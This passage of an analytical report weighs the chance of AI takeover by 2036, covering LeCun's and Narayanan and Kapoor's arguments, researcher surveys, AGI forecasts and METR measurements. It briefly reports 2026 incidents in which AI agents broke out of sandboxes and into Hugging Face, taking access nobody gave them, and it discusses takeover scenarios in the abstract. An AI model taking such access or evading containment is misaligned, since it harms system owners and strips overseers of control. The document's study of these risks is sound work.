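LeCun's main technical argument is about the first factor, whether AI capable of takeover will exist within ten years. Today's leading systems are built around large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. LeCun regards this approach as essentially a dead end, according to Brown University (2026). He thinks AI needs a "world model", which would let a system plan by predicting the results of its actions.

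Yann LeCun's evidence is the gap between what AI can do on a screen and what it can do in the physical world. In a speech in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggle with household chores that many ten-year-olds manage without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), in Chinese). He says in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that present methods will not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while", and that AI researchers have long been too optimistic about when it will arrive. When asked at a summit in India earlier in 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he replied "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026)).

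The blog post *On AI Doom* makes the case more fully. Early language models improved because companies trained them on vastly more text, but usable text is running out. Recent progress has come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. At first, this used very little computing power. Raising it from a thousandth of the computing power spent on learning from text to an equal amount only doubles the total, but another thousandfold increase would multiply the total by about 500. Practising mathematics also seems to do little to improve a model's ability in distant fields such as law, whereas a person can learn almost anything from a few examples.

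The blogger is about 85 percent sure that the current approach will not produce AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as an average professional at virtually all economically valuable mental work. He gives a 25 percent chance that one or two breakthroughs in design will produce it within ten years. Adding the 15 percent for current methods makes 40 percent. He thinks a takeover would probably require superintelligence, so his first factor should be lower than 40 percent. But even for someone who put it at 10 percent, the other two factors would have to multiply to one in a thousand to reach LeCun's 0.01 percent.

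LeCun is himself trying to build systems that overcome the limits he sees in language models, through AMI Labs. If the company succeeds by the early 2030s, those limits will no longer be a reason to expect a safe decade.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, takes nearly the opposite view of progress. In a November 2026 essay described in The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he says the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. He finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints. He considers the clearest sign of change to be a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced that month.

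LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics, so the proof does not refute him. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he said in Seoul that outside mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge that people have accumulated. The exception is awkward because AI research is largely mathematics and software, so an AI that was good at little else might still speed up the search for the new designs that LeCun considers necessary. His answer is that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity.

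Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, goes further and calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. In an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), he says Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies could then pool what they learn and improve exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He is objecting to one route to superintelligence, and Jurkovic's argument that AI will automate AI research does not require anyone to understand the brain.

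Ng compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem too distant to work on now. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. Even if Marcus won, AGI could arrive in 2031, leaving five years for a takeover before 2036. Both statements predate this year's advances, so they are weak evidence of what either man would now say about the next ten years.

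### No drive to dominate

LeCun's second argument is that even a very intelligent AI would not try to take control. He thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with dominance. In The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he points out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. In his view, people form hierarchies because they have an urge to dominate, which is stronger in some than in others, and a machine would have no such urge unless somebody built it in.

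The usual reply, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, is that an AI could seek control without any urge to dominate, because control would help it achieve whatever other goals it has. LeCun's comparison with companies also covers only differences between people, which are small.

LeCun does not expect anyone to build a powerful AI without safeguards. According to 박, LeCun says developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. But engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, so the comparison holds only if progress is, as LeCun expects, gradual enough for developers to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

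The incidents of summer 2026 are the closest thing to a test so far. LeCun says that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini). Marks points out that nobody had asked for the break-ins. Both can be true, because the agents had a task but chose how to carry it out. This supports LeCun's claim that they had no wish to dominate anyone, but it also shows that an AI can take access that people did not give it without such a wish.

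Jordan blames bad engineering too. He says that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, but that OpenAI let its agents do anything and encouraged them.

If LeCun and Jordan are right, companies could prevent these incidents. But LeCun says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Jordan expects more incidents. Someone who agrees with them about the companies should raise their estimate of the third factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A near-zero total then depends even more on the claim that no AI capable of takeover will exist.

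Vermeer's argument, by contrast, is directly about whether an attempt would succeed. He and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They concluded that each would require human action and that anyone attempting it would have to overcome significant constraints. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) uses this work to support an unqualified no, although the RAND researchers did not rule extinction out. Like the XPT teams' point about logistics, Vermeer's argument is weaker against takeover than against extinction.

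### Narayanan and Kapoor: capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become far more advanced than it is today. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people can still keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades.

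Some researchers who put the chance near zero distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world. They argue that humans became powerful through their tools, not through raw intelligence, and that AI is another tool that can make humans more powerful. On this view, a more capable AI does not automatically gain power of its own. People decide what it may control, and they usually decide slowly. A company first has to turn a new method into a product. Individuals and firms then have to adopt it, and often reorganise their work, before it spreads through society.

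Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how slowly new technology comes into use. They collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. One more complex system, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Electric generators did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

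Slow adoption is a better argument against takeover by 2036 than against takeover at any date. If armies, banks and power companies take until 2050 to put AI in charge of anything important, an AI that tries to take control in 2036 will have far fewer important systems to use. In the meantime, people can monitor AI systems, give each one only the access it needs and install fail-safes. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading.

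Competition might shorten the delays. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that in the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China create special economic zones free of some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles are especially strong where mistakes are dangerous. For example, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand each round of road tests only as far as safety allowed.

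A greater difficulty is that an AI might act without permission. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI that breaks into computer systems. For such attacks, their case depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the forty years of slow electrification are not evidence about that. They want governments to invest in making society more resilient. Slow adoption would still make it harder for an AI to run the world after breaking in, because fewer factories and machines would work without people.

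They have also updated their view of what AI agents can do. In 2025 they described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents. In another post from May 2026, they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt turned out to be many thousands of lines long. However, they accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Both posts predate the attack on Hugging Face.

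The thesis that AI is a normal technology is about how people use AI, not how fast it improves, so better agents do not refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tell readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they may not quite understand it. An impressive model is equally weak evidence against the thesis. Even Wang says that what AI still lacks is specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to take a long time.

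They write that they "have not tried to quantify probabilities" and are describing the median outcome, so it would be wrong to credit them with a near-zero estimate. A person could agree that people will most likely stay in control and still give takeover a 10 percent chance. They have argued separately that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They say they don't know what will follow the world they describe, so they do not claim that people will stay in control forever.

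People who stay in control of AI may also have less power than it seems. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. This would not be a takeover, because the executives could still overrule the AI, at least formally, but it could be the start of a gradual handover of power.

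## What surveys of AI researchers say about the next ten years

LeCun and Hinton, who won the same prize, give figures for the risk from AI that differ by a factor of about a thousand. Surveys can show what more typical researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run some of the largest. It sent questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed its 2026 attendees. The University of Queensland and MIT asked experts about many kinds of danger from AI. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the news site Cybernews ran smaller polls.

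None of these surveys asked for the probability that AI takes control within ten years.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None, or 100 years | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same | None | Median 10% |
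| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Queensland and MIT, 2026 | 272 AI experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society | Five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks if nobody acts |
| Svenska Dagbladet | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control | Before 2050 | Divided, with the highest answers at 60–80% |
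| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI causes a catastrophe | This century | Over four in ten gave at least 10% |

### AI Impacts: a median of 5 percent, then 10

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, which invited everyone who had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. Respondents first imagined that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, exists. They assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent then received one of three questions about extinction.

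| What the question covered | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause such an outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

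The question about human inability to control AI is the closest to a question about takeover, though it also covers gradual loss of control. Its median answer is higher than the median for the general question about AI advances. This is probably an effect of wording, because the narrower question should have the lower median.

Only one of the four questions has a time limit, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives as 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent with or without the limit. This could mean that researchers expect nearly all of the danger within a century. But people tend to answer such surveys in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 percent even when many individual answers change. The share of respondents who answered at least 10 percent was 6 percentage points lower with the limit.

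*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer to the general question as 16.2 percent. The mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the paper.

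Opinion probably changed much less than the doubled median suggests. In 2023, 47 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more, so raising that share by a few percentage points would move the median from 5 percent to 10. In 2024, across all three questions about extinction, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent. The mean rose by only about an eighth.

In the same pooled answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10 percent, but 26 percent of the researchers put it at 25 percent or more, which is at least as high as the median at the Summit on Existential Security. Half of the researchers gave less than 10 percent.

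All of these people answered before the AI incidents of 2026, and their answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Nobody has put the same questions to a comparable group since then. The closest equivalent is the Cybernews poll of October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That is close to the 41 to 51 percent in the AI Impacts surveys, although Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers and asked about a different event.

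People who quote these surveys often report the chance of disempowerment as the chance of death. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 results that gave a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the programme The Impact that the median researcher sees roughly a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The general question doesn't include the condition "if we keep building it", and the 10 percent also covers outcomes in which AI rules over a living humanity.

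Researchers can give such answers and still worry more about other things. AI Impacts asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 and 43 percent for two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. A separate study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most, and only 3 percent named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Responsible AI UK presents this as correcting media hype. The result shows that extinction is not what most researchers think about first, but it doesn't measure how likely they consider it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent over a century might reasonably name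 misinformation because it is already happening.

### Who gets asked and who answers

Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and 10 percent did in 2024. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argues that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk and may not have opened the survey.

An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 15 percent who answered had a mean estimate of 16.2 percent, while everyone else would have answered 1 percent on average. The mean for the whole group would then be

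15% × 16.2% + 85% × 1% ≈ 3.3%

Such a large difference is unlikely, because AI Impacts paid participants and gave few hints about the questions before people agreed to take part, so researchers could hardly have declined because the survey was about extinction. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10 percent of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. But those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher estimates, so even a moderate surplus of them would push the results up.

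Other kinds of selection could bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make powerful AI seem closer. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it uses to find participants. If Hubinger and Marks are typical of their colleagues, a fuller sample would give higher estimates.

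Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, roughly ten times the researchers' 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI and existential risk, so they were not a random sample of any wider group. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI development without any restraint.

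The other example is a 2021 survey in which 44 people at organisations working on long-term risks from AI estimated how likely it is that the future will lose most of its value because AI systems do not do what people intended. The median estimate was 70 percent among the five MIRI employees and 26 percent among respondents from other named organisations. In a survey this small, a few more or fewer MIRI employees would noticeably change the overall mean.

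### The Summit on Existential Security

The 59 people in the Summit survey were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields who agreed to share their answers. In February 2026 they estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent. Nine people gave 70 percent or more.

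These figures are probably too high to use as estimates of AI takeover, even by 2100, because the question does not mention AI. A nuclear war or an engineered plague that ended humanity would also count. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One excluded futures in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if people as they are today no longer exist. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Because they define the term differently, these two respondents could expect the same future and still give different estimates.

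Some of the 25 percent may also reflect the chance that people use AI to seize power. Asked where the field should direct more of its effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose this danger, which includes outcomes such as a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents slightly favored devoting fewer resources to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. This doesn't mean they consider such a takeover unlikely, since a person might want to move resources away from a large danger that already gets most of the attention. Nearly all of the preference for fewer resources came from respondents who expect AGI after 2032.

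Several readers criticised the choice of guests when the organisers published the results online. One argued that the guest list favoured people who already shared a particular set of ideas and who represent maybe 30 percent of thinking about existential risk. The organisers had given the guests essays by well-known members of the same group before asking for their opinions. The critic thought it misleading to present the result as agreement among the field's leaders.

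The organiser who replied accepted that guests at a meeting about existential risk had been selected for taking it seriously. He disputed that the essays had much influence. The organisers had recommended a few at first but soon ranked them by the guests' votes, and he thought many guests had answered the survey before reading any. He concluded from the survey that leading thinkers hold a wide range of views.

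The complaint about essays applies more to the answers about funding than to the 25 percent estimate. People who work on existential risk have usually thought about its probability for years, so a few essays are unlikely to have changed their estimates much. The choice of guests matters more, but it is hard to say whether a broader list would have lowered the median. Another critic wanted the organisers to invite the strongest dissenters from several camps, including MIRI and the campaign to pause AI, whose members tend to be more pessimistic, and academic machine learning, where people are often less so. A different reader pointed out that experts who worry about present-day harms and don't expect AGI soon would rarely attend such a meeting. Including them would probably have lowered the estimate.

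Shlegeris gave his 35 percent estimate for takeover within ten years in the survey's comment section. That is higher than the median attendee's estimate for 2100, even though his covers a narrower event and a much shorter period.

### Short periods with a lower bar

Researchers at Queensland and MIT asked 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the wider community about 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk, the experts estimated the chances of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. They answered anonymously over three rounds, an approach known as the Delphi method.

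The highest level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below an existential catastrophe. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and LEAP's threshold is 800 times higher. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the experts' 10 percent shortly after Hinton's 10 percent for the death of all humans. It rightly adds that the experts' figure is less alarming, but a reader who remembers only the two percentages could easily miss how different the events are.

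Of the 24 risks in the survey, AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes is the closest to takeover. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) gives no separate probability for it. The university lists the experts' top priorities as AI cyberattacks, weapons development, competition between developers and failures of governance. Even if there were a figure for AI pursuing its own goals, it would be hard to use as an estimate of takeover, because such an AI could destroy $100 billion without gaining control of anything.

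In these results, the number of risks with more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 18 to five if pragmatic safeguards are in place.

Neither number gives the overall chance of a catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The 18 headings overlap heavily. Competition between developers, for example, could lead a company to release a system that helps criminals build weapons, and any resulting disaster would count under several headings. If all 18 described the same disasters, the total could be as low as 10 percent, so the university says "at least".

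Cybernews also asked about the next five years, but in words instead of percentages. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity in that time, 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. A major risk can exist without anything going wrong, so a person who gives a 3 percent chance of takeover might well have answered "very plausible".

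The same poll did ask which danger will be the greatest over the next ten years. Alliancy reports that malicious use by people came first with 37.9 percent, followed by economic and political effects with 28.2 percent. AI pursuing the wrong goals ranked lower. The ranking indicates what researchers fear most, but not how likely they think a takeover is. Someone could rank misuse first and still put the chance of takeover at 10 percent.

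### From 2100 to 2036

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the probability of milestones such as high-level machine intelligence within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, but it did not ask about extinction this way. Anyone who wants a ten-year estimate from these surveys must therefore decide how to spread the risk over time, and this decision can affect the estimate more than the survey answer does.

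The Summit's median is a good example. A 25 percent chance of disaster before 2100 means a 75 percent chance of getting through the remaining 74 years. If the risk is the same in every year, the chance of disaster in the first ten is

1 − 0.75^(10/74) ≈ 4%

But the same respondents expect AGI soon. They defined it as AI that can fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and their median date for a 50 percent chance of it was 2033. If the danger comes mainly in the first few years after AGI, much of the 25 percent falls before 2037. The table shows what different assumptions imply for a person who answers 25 percent. The conversions are this report's calculations, not estimates by anyone at the Summit.

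| Assumption about timing | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the century's risk falls by 2036, as the XPT superforecasters expected | 2.5% |
| The risk is the same every year | 4% |
| The danger comes at once when AGI arrives, and AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then | 15% |
| AGI arrives in 2033, and nine-tenths of the danger comes by the end of 2036 | 22.5% |

The same answer is thus consistent with a ten-year estimate well below Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" and with one of about 20 percent. The last row is the least typical because it treats the arrival of AGI in 2033 as certain, while the median respondent gave it only an even chance by then.

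The survey offers a little evidence about which assumption its respondents would choose. Those who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher estimates of the risk by 2100, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in AGI dates account for about 6 percent of the variation in the risk estimates. A correlation this weak is roughly what one would expect if all the respondents thought that disaster would follow AGI quickly or not at all, since nearly all of them expect AGI long before 2100. It would also fit if many of them were thinking about slower dangers. A question about the risk by 2036 would have distinguished these two possibilities.

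For the broader population of AI researchers, the ten-year figures are lower. An evenly spread 5 percent risk over 100 years is about 0.5 percent per decade. If the danger comes only with high-level machine intelligence, its expected date matters as well. The 2023 respondents gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, and a straight line between the two gives 28 percent by the end of 2036. Assuming that such machines are almost certain within the century and are equally dangerous whenever they arrive,

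28% × 5% = 1.4%

By December 2024, the date by which such machines had an even chance of existing had moved forward to 2042, and the median risk had risen to 10 percent. Multiplying that risk by the chance of about 40 percent that such machines exist by 2036 would give 4 percent. This is an upper value for the median, since the 10 percent has no end date and some of the risk may fall in later centuries.

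Many researchers would choose a lower figure, because they expect a long gap between AI that matches human workers and AI that far surpasses them. In 2023, their median answer was a 10 percent chance that AI vastly better than humans in all professions would exist two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60 percent chance thirty years after. If takeover requires such an AI, most of the risk they foresee falls well after 2036.

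On these assumptions, the median AI researcher's estimate is closer to the LEAP experts' than to Hinton's or Hubinger's. The LEAP experts' figures imply about a 0.8 percent chance by 2036 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. But these conversions combine medians from separate questions, and a single researcher may not hold all of the views involved. They also leave out the worried quarter of researchers. A researcher who gives 25 percent and expects AGI soon could have the same ten-year estimate as many people at the Summit.

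Svenska Dagbladet's poll asked about the period before 2050, so its answers need less conversion to give ten-year estimates. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, 60 to 80 percent, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, their ten-year estimates would be between about one third and one half. Some respondents considered the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, while others thought too little is known to estimate it.

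In an August 2020 survey, 75 people who work on risks from AI gave a median estimate of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and 5 percent for one within the next 50 years. The means were 23 and 12 percent. These specialists therefore expected roughly half of the danger to come after 2070, and spreading the 5 percent median evenly over the 50 years would give only about 1 percent per decade. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and anyone who has since moved their date for AGI from the 2050s to the early 2030s would have reason to place much more of the danger before 2036.

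## Whether AI able to take control will exist by 2036

The share of the risk that falls before 2036 depends first on whether AI capable of a takeover exists by then. Disagreement about this hardly affects estimates for 2100, but it can change a ten-year estimate severalfold.

### Forecasts of AGI and superintelligence

Forecasters rarely estimate when AI will be capable of a takeover. They instead estimate when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and their definitions vary. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* and listed his own forecasts in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. Most of the dates below are medians, meaning the forecaster sees an even chance of arrival by then.

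| Forecaster | When given | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | AGI, if nobody deliberately slows down | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus users | By early 2026 | AI that passes a set list of tests | About 2030 |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | AI that can fully automate over 90% of 2025's jobs | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | January 2026 | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
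| Alexander | June 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The estimates differ partly because their definitions differ. LEAP's definition of AGI isn't met if people still outperform AI in even one profession, while Alexander's allows for many such professions. LEAP's date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the median expert puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at less than even.

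*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by RAND, reports that the framing of a question can also shift forecast dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The RAND researchers think the later date includes the time needed to put the machines to work. Some respondents may also find it easier to imagine machines doing every task than replacing every profession.

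The RAND researchers found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates, so better definitions would not remove the disagreement.

Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had superintelligence arriving by early 2028. Alexander gave only about a 20 percent chance that progress would be that fast. eWeek reported that by January 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved superintelligence to around 2034, but the project has since moved its dates earlier again. All these dates fall before 2036, but a median of 2034 leaves only two years for a takeover.

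Company leaders tend to expect AGI early. The RAND researchers mention some who expected it within one to four years as of early 2026. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but Altman has acknowledged that the company could fail outright at this goal.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, the nonprofit where Jurkovic works, produces the best-known measurements of how fast AI is improving. It gives AI models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold per year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, puts the growth since 2024 at about tenfold per year.

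*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

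METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because a test cannot measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks. To get this result, it had to add tasks that it estimates would take people far longer.

A work year is about 50 work weeks, so AI would need about 5.6 more doublings to be able to finish a year's work. At 3.6 months each, that would take 20 months. At the old rate of seven months, it would take a little over three years, until early 2030. So even if progress slowed to half its present speed, AI would reach this level well before 2036.

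The trend is less informative about work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes long to confirm. A takeover would be an extreme case, because the AI would have to predict how governments, armies and other AI systems would react, and could not practise in the real world without alerting people.

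Naam, who compares such forecasts with real work inside AI companies, calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how METR counts time. It uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and an expert may need only a tenth as long for the same task.

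But even a hundredfold gap would close in fewer than seven doublings, which would take two years at the latest rate and about four at the old one. For a ten-year estimate, Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more than its current size.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at these low success rates more than doubled in seven months.

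Naam's objection is about tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. A low success rate may be good enough for research, since people can discard failed attempts and try again. An AI attempting a takeover would need to be much more reliable, because one visible failure could lead people to shut it down.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

All these extrapolations assume that the doubling time stays roughly constant, but it could shorten if AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that led Jurkovic to move his dates, attempts to measure this from inside a company. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

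They found that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that METR warns progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

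METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings may be compatible, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments as well as on computing power for training.

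Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy if the acceleration is real, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement.

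If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities improve through better software and more computing power for training. If, for example, each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and computing power still does, software must now contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. Cotra estimates that software progress has to be about two to three times as fast as before.

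Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Her result is close to the twelvefold gain in productivity that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

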